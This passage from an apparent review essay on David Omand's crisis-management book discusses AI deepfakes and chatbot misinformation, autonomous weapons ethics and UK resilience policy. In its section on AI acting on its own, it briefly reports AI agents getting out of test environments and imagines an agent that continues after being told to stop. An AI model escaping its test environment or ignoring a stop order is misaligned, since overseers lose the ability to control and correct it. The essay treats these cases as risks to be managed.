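He gave similar advice in March 2026, when the podcast's host asked what companies and policymakers could do about deepfakes and deliberate misinformation. He said people should take care and put aside what they want to see, because deceptions usually match what their targets secretly want to hear. His example was a defector who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and who faked much of what he told German intelligence about Iraq's mobile biological weapons trailers. The Pentagon believed him because his account confirmed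 existing fears. Omand added that people tend to argue away details that don't fit, like a scientist who deletes the stray points from a graph.

This is good advice for an analyst with time to compare other reports, but it is less useful to the public in the first hours after an attack. The best recent evidence on that period comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. A grants programme of the government's AI Security Institute supported the work, as Stockwell (2025) wrote in *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

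CETaS published its study in February 2026. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that the researchers reviewed existing work, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and ran a simulated security incident. They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which false or inflammatory material involving AI played a part.

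The first was the murder of three girls in Southport, in north-west England, in July 2024, which led to days of anti-Muslim rioting. A website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news after major incidents* reports that the site's owners had set it up through a service that offers AI-generated content to people who want "passive income". It also cites an estimate of 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages. If many of these sites exist to make money, Omand was right in 2023 to look first at human motives. The researchers likewise want Ofcom, the communications regulator, to examine the advertising that pays for such material.

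His account of deception fits some cases better than others. Stockwell (2026), in *Riot Starter*, describes a deepfake that appeared to show a survivor of the December 2025 terrorist attack at Bondi Beach, Australia, faking his injuries. Social media users viewed it more than ten million times. People who already believed that Israel had staged the attack saw what they wanted to see, as Omand would expect. But during the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, both sides circulated AI-generated videos of missile strikes on cities, which civilians looking for somewhere safe had no wish to believe.

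Chatbots add a problem that lessons in reasoning may not solve. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, labelled a genuine police video of a London protest fake and a Bondi deepfake real. During the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, it misidentified old footage from an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. Someone who doubted a picture and asked Grok about it could have ended up worse informed. CETaS wants chatbots to display a warning that their answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding, which is close to what Omand asked for in June 2024.

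The count of 15 crises shows how often AI was involved, but not how much harm it added. There were also many ordinary rumours about Southport. Stockwell writes that after a car drove into crowds at Liverpool football club's victory parade in 2025, inauthentic accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker. The other 60% presumably came from real people.

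A parliamentary inquiry blamed the shortage of facts about the Southport suspect for creating "a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". In *Intelligence, AI, Five Eyes & Resilience with Sir David Omand* (2024), a Technology and Security podcast, Omand and his host had compared flows of information to supply chains, and the shortage at Southport fits that comparison. Omand warns that leaders' first statements may prove false, which is a reason to wait, but waiting leaves room for rumours. The best course is probably for the authorities to say early what they know and what they don't, as he says good intelligence analysts do.

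AI may also help to correct falsehoods. Researchers tested a chatbot called DebunkBot on 2,000 people who believed at least one conspiracy theory. Stockwell reports that it reduced their confidence in the theory by 20%, and that some of the effect lasted two months. But DebunkBot draws on a large body of established facts about each theory, and those facts aren't available an hour after an attack.

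### Autonomous weapons

Omand has changed his mind about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. In 2014 he chaired a commission on drones that included retired air force officers, ethicists and engineers. It concluded that nobody could program such weapons to follow the Geneva Conventions in ground combat, because they could not reliably tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. In the 2023 interview he said he found the prospect "scary" and would have favoured an international agreement, though he thought world leaders' incentives worked against one.

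In June 2026 he told the Cheltenham Science Festival that he now thinks it should be possible to train an AI system to act ethically. He gives three reasons in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay adapted from the talk. AI has become far more capable. Hypersonic missiles and drone swarms may leave a warship's crew only seconds to respond. He also says Russia and China have already fielded weapons that can kill without a human decision, so European countries would be sending their forces to fight at a disadvantage.

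Omand proposes that commanders set numerical weights in advance, for instance on military advantage against harm to civilians, and that the machine apply them. Humans would go from being "in the loop", deciding on each attack, to being "on the loop", setting limits and stepping in if something goes wrong. The system would log its weights, and the commander who set them would answer for mistakes. Omand argues that this would make decisions easier to examine than those a soldier makes in three seconds under fire.

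An invented rule shows how this might work. The weapon fires if

confidence in the target × military value > weight × expected civilian deaths

Suppose the target has a value of 10, the system is 90% confident that it is legitimate, and it expects two civilian deaths. If each death has a weight of 4, the target scores 9 against 8 for the deaths, and the weapon fires. If the weight is 5, the score is 9 against 10, and it does not fire. Anyone can inspect the weight the commander chose, which is what Omand wants.

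But suppose the weight is 4 and the system's confidence should have been 50%, because its software mistakes a common type of van for a military vehicle. The correct comparison is 5 against 8, so the weapon should not fire, but it does. The commander's weight was reasonable, and the log shows nothing wrong with it. Accountability would then depend on who built and tested the recognition software, which Omand's answer, "The commander who set the weights", does not cover. Every drone with the same software could also make this mistake on the same day, whereas a tired soldier would make it once, and this risk of simultaneous failure is what worries cyber insurers.

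Omand does not claim that machines can be moral agents, and he accepts that a crowded city is much harder than the open sea. His argument about speed is strongest at sea and in air defence, where the targets are often missiles or drones. It gives less reason to let a machine decide whom to kill in a street, where a human will sometimes have time to think.

Omand sees no realistic possibility of a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for such a ban in July 2026 and described the weapons as "morally repugnant" (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*). That November, governments at a UN arms conference agreed to start developing rules, though The Science Diplomat reported that they had not decided whether the rules would be binding. This is well short of a ban, so Omand's prediction holds for now. Rules that made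 a named commander responsible for each system might fit his proposal.

### AI that acts on its own

In the 2024 foreword and article, the 2023 and March 2026 interviews, and the Cheltenham essay, Omand discusses people misusing AI and machines making errors, but not AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. When he turned to existential risks in the March 2026 interview, he named climate change and then a possible Chinese blockade of Taiwan, whose consequences he thought very difficult to calculate.

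The head of MI6 warned of this danger in her December 2026 speech, saying that AI could threaten human control, infrastructure and encryption, according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed earlier that year that AI agents got out of test environments, Reuters reported. Omand's 2023 view that human motives drive the danger is hard to apply to such cases, because an agent may leave its test environment without anyone wanting it to. His rubber levers test applies more easily, since an operator whose agent carries on after being told to stop has lost control in the sense he describes.

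## How was the book received, and has its case for resilience held up?

*How to Survive a Crisis* had a favourable reception, but it seems to have drawn only a handful of independent reviews, and much of the praise comes from the paperback's own opening pages.

### Reviews and endorsements

Those pages quote twelve people, four of whom held senior posts in Omand's field: Sir Alex Younger, a former chief of MI6; Jonathan Evans, a former head of MI5; Peter Ricketts, a former national security adviser; and George Robertson, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary general. The historian Christopher Andrew calls it "probably the best book ever written on crisis management". Lord Harris, who also praises it, chairs the National Preparedness Commission, an independent body that argues for more resilience. Omand had joined the commission by March 2024. The endorsements are weak evidence of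 quality because publishers collect them to sell books and don't print lukewarm ones, though these people know the subject and may well mean what they wrote.

The paperback also quotes Joshua Huminski's review in Diplomatic Courier, an international affairs magazine. He calls the book "a masterclass in how to respond to and manage a crisis" and praises its short histories of recent crises and its insights into how people behave in them. The publisher chose these excerpts, so they may omit any reservations he had.

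In the most useful independent review, published in Militaire Spectator, Claver and Reyn describe the book as part analysis, part handbook and part professional autobiography, and welcome how often Omand draws on his own experience. Despite their complaint about tipping points, they recommend it, both for that experience and because Europe has to prepare for a possible large-scale war. They accept his main message that investing in resilience considerably improves the chances of surviving a crisis, and note that the Dutch chief of defence had recently made a similar point. They don't ask how much a country should spend, or how to tell whether the spending had worked.

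*How to Survive a Crisis* seems to have attracted less attention than Omand's previous book, *How Spies Think*. Braithwaite's *Demystifying the world of espionage* (2020) reviewed the earlier book for The Spectator, Bennett and Scarlett's *Book Review* covered it for the journal of the defence think tank RUSI, and it won the 2022 Neave Book Prize. The Irish Times and Rees reviewed *How to Survive a Crisis*, and it had a few admirers online, including a blogger who would return to it in a crisis. Its central recommendation has probably had less public scrutiny than it deserves.

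### Can anyone measure resilience?

The recommendation is to spend more on resilience. In the March 2024 foreword, Omand wrote that the case for investing more in it than the G7 governments have so far committed is "becoming unanswerable". Three months later, in *Investing in resilience*, he conceded a point that makes it hard to say how much more they should invest.

Resilience started as an engineering term for the energy a material can absorb under force and release afterwards. Engineers can calculate it by pulling on a steel bar and plotting the stress (force per unit of area) against the strain (how far the bar stretches, as a fraction of its length). Until the bar reaches the limit beyond which it will not spring back fully, the plot is close to a straight line, so the area under it is a triangle:

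Resilience = ½ × stress at the limit × strain at the limit

For ordinary structural steel, the stress at the elastic limit is about 250 million pascals and the strain about 0.00125, so the steel can absorb roughly 156,000 joules per cubic metre. A steel with the same stiffness and twice the stress limit could absorb four times as much, because the strain at the limit also doubles. Engineers can therefore use this figure to rank materials and choose one.

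Omand says that no absolute measure of this kind exists for a complex system. One of his examples is the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal. Shipping has no single kind of load or stretch to plot against each other. The damage is also not proportional to the fault, since the same ship stranded in the open ocean would have disrupted very little. He concludes that resilience is "at best, a metaphor", and that it is hard to see how anyone could work out the "right" level of spending for a company's board.

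Suppose a backup system costs £1 million a year and would avoid a £100 million loss. As in the earlier example of a warning, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of the loss is above 1%. If analysts can say only that the chance is between 0.2% and 5%, the expected saving is between £200,000 and £5 million a year, and the board could defend either buying the system or going without it.

Real estimates can be much worse. The peer who opened a House of Lords debate in January 2023 recalled being told that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, he said, about 211,000 people had died. A budget in proportion to the official estimate would have been about 2,000 times too small. The error also weakens Omand's claim that the outbreak was no strategic surprise, because officials had foreseen the type of event but not its size.

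Omand's fallback is to fix at least the most glaring vulnerabilities and give priority to measures that help against many kinds of disruption. Giving priority to broad measures makes sense even when the chance of each disruption is hard to estimate. If the same backup system helped equally in six separate kinds of emergency, each with a chance between 0.2% and 5%, it would save an average of £1.2 million a year even at the bottom of that range, and the board should buy it.

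But the fallback provides no way to decide when to stop spending, and many weaknesses are obvious only in hindsight. For example, a teaching hospital had to stop operations in 2000 because it lacked shrink-wrap, which nobody had identified as a weakness.

Omand's concession applies to the overall resilience of a system, but narrower measurements are possible. For example, a hospital can test how many hours it can run on its own generators. Marsh McLennan's *Building confidence in the future*, a report for the National Preparedness Commission, calls for a more ambitious and nuanced approach to measurement.

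Banking has probably gone furthest, because regulators can estimate what a recession would do to a bank's capital when both losses and capital are measured in money. The method has limits, though, because extra capital would not restart a payment system that attackers had shut down. Omand told a Bank of England conference in November 2026 that attempts to destabilise the financial system are increasingly likely (Popowicz, 2026, *Ex-intelligence chief warns central banks to be vigilant*).

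### Why governments put off prevention

In the foreword, Omand blames underinvestment on a political impulse to fend off "the wolves closest to the electoral sledge". Flood defences like those in the earlier example, which save £10 million a year on average, would repay a cost of £100 million in ten years, but only half of it by an election five years after construction. A government that counted only the benefits before that election would reject the scheme.

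The way government is organised makes this worse. Omand points out that many potential crises cross departmental boundaries, so the department that pays for prevention may not be the one that benefits.

His best example is water. He says that, at the rate of investment when he wrote, British demand would exceed supply as early as 2036, and emergency supplies might cost as much as £1.8 billion a day. 2036 was at least three general elections away. Ignorance can't fully explain a delay, because somebody had already estimated the date and the cost.

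Governments neglect prevention in general, but a particular measure may still not be worth its price. They can also spend badly once a danger has arrived, as the UK governments did when they wasted £9.9 billion on protective equipment. Omand says of the 89 acute risks in the 2023 register that there is "too much to do and too little money to do it with". Money spent on one risk has to come from another, or from something else the public wants.

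### British policy since 2023

The British government has produced many plans. Omand counted 556 uses of the word "resilience" in its Resilience Framework, and noted that the framework widened the word's meaning to include anticipating and preventing trouble.

In July 2025 the government published a Resilience Action Plan and a separate analysis of chronic risks. The analysis covered many more risks than the 2023 register, which had given only four examples, including AI. This answered Omand's complaint about the register, at least on paper, though there is no evidence that his book prompted it. But he had also asked for strategies to manage such risks and for the centre of government to treat them as a key task, which is harder than agreeing on a list.

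In the House of Lords debate *Government Resilience Action Plan*, peers welcomed the plan but had doubts about the details. One asked which types of pandemic Pegasus, a planned national exercise, would cover, because preparations before Covid-19 had concentrated on the wrong type. The government has since announced Be Ready, a three-year campaign to tell the public how to prepare for emergencies.

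Legislation has been slower. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would set security requirements for important services, has been in development for more than five years. The government introduced it to the House of Commons in 2025, and it was still before Parliament in mid-November 2026, nine years after WannaCry. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the bill leaves out most of the public sector. A senior official in the government's own cyber unit told peers that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience", which Omand would probably call a slow-burn problem.

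### The House of Lords report of November 2026

*Are we ready?*, published by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee on 16 November 2026, is the fullest recent assessment of Britain's preparations. The committee found that the UK is underprepared and that the government "appears complacent".

Its main criticism of existing plans is that most deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and do not allow for several at once or for one that sets off another. Omand gives a similar warning in his foreword, which describes how flooding hindered the rescue effort after Japan's 2024 earthquake.

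The committee's most striking evidence is about medicines. Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for its penicillin antibiotics and has made no antibiotics of its own since its last plant closed in 2025. The closure came two years after Omand's book was published and five years after the pandemic exposed the shortage of protective equipment. The committee wants supply chains to move from "just-in-time" to "just-in-case", with more domestic production and larger reserves. Omand similarly advises keeping stocks and local manufacturing capacity.

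The committee recommends that a Cabinet minister be solely responsible for resilience, supported by a chief resilience officer, and that the prime minister make a yearly statement to Parliament. It also wants a single national strategy, to be produced within six months according to EconoTimes' *UK Lords Panel Urges Cross-Sector Tests for Emergency Plans* (2026). It would give legal status and steady funding to Local Resilience Forums, through which councils and emergency services plan together. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) also lists recommendations for a preparedness booklet for every household and an emergency app in several languages.

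A dedicated minister would give at least one politician a career interest in prevention, but would face the same elections as other politicians. Two other recommendations may do more to address the difficulties Omand describes. The committee wants the law to require companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests, and wants the government to publish how Britain performs against NATO's seven baseline requirements for civil preparedness. Voters and Parliament could then see particular gaps open or close, which would let a government show results from its spending before a disaster happens. Neither measure would determine the right total budget.

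The committee is more critical than Omand of how government is organised. He thinks Britain covers acute risks well through COBR and the "Gold Command" system for directing the response to major incidents. The committee found dozens of mostly unconnected committees, strategies and plans, and it wants better command and control to put national plans into practice. Like the Covid-19 inquiry's findings, this suggests that Omand has too much confidence in the system he helped to run.

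The committee's case, like Omand's, is weakest on cost. The committee says that preparing is "markedly cheaper" than putting things right after a disaster, and notes that recovery from cyberattacks costs Britain £14.7 billion a year. But that is the cost of the damage, and the saving depends on how much of it prevention would avoid. For example, a programme costing £2 billion a year would lose money if it cut the damage by a tenth, saving £1.47 billion, but would pay for itself if it cut the damage by a fifth. The claim is plausible for cheap precautions such as installing free software updates. It is much less certain for rebuilding a domestic antibiotics industry, where the better argument is that patients may have no substitute if imports stop.

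The similarity between the two arguments does not show that the book influenced the committee. The January 2023 debate was about a Lords report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which made a similar case before Omand's book appeared. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee heard evidence from Lord Harris on 26 March 2026 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026) and from three former ministers, officials and advisers on 9 July (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Omand was not a witness at either hearing.

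The Cabinet Office said on the day of publication that it would carefully review the report. It agreed that building resilience needs action across government and society, and said, "That is exactly what this government is doing." Governments normally reply formally to Lords committees within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027.
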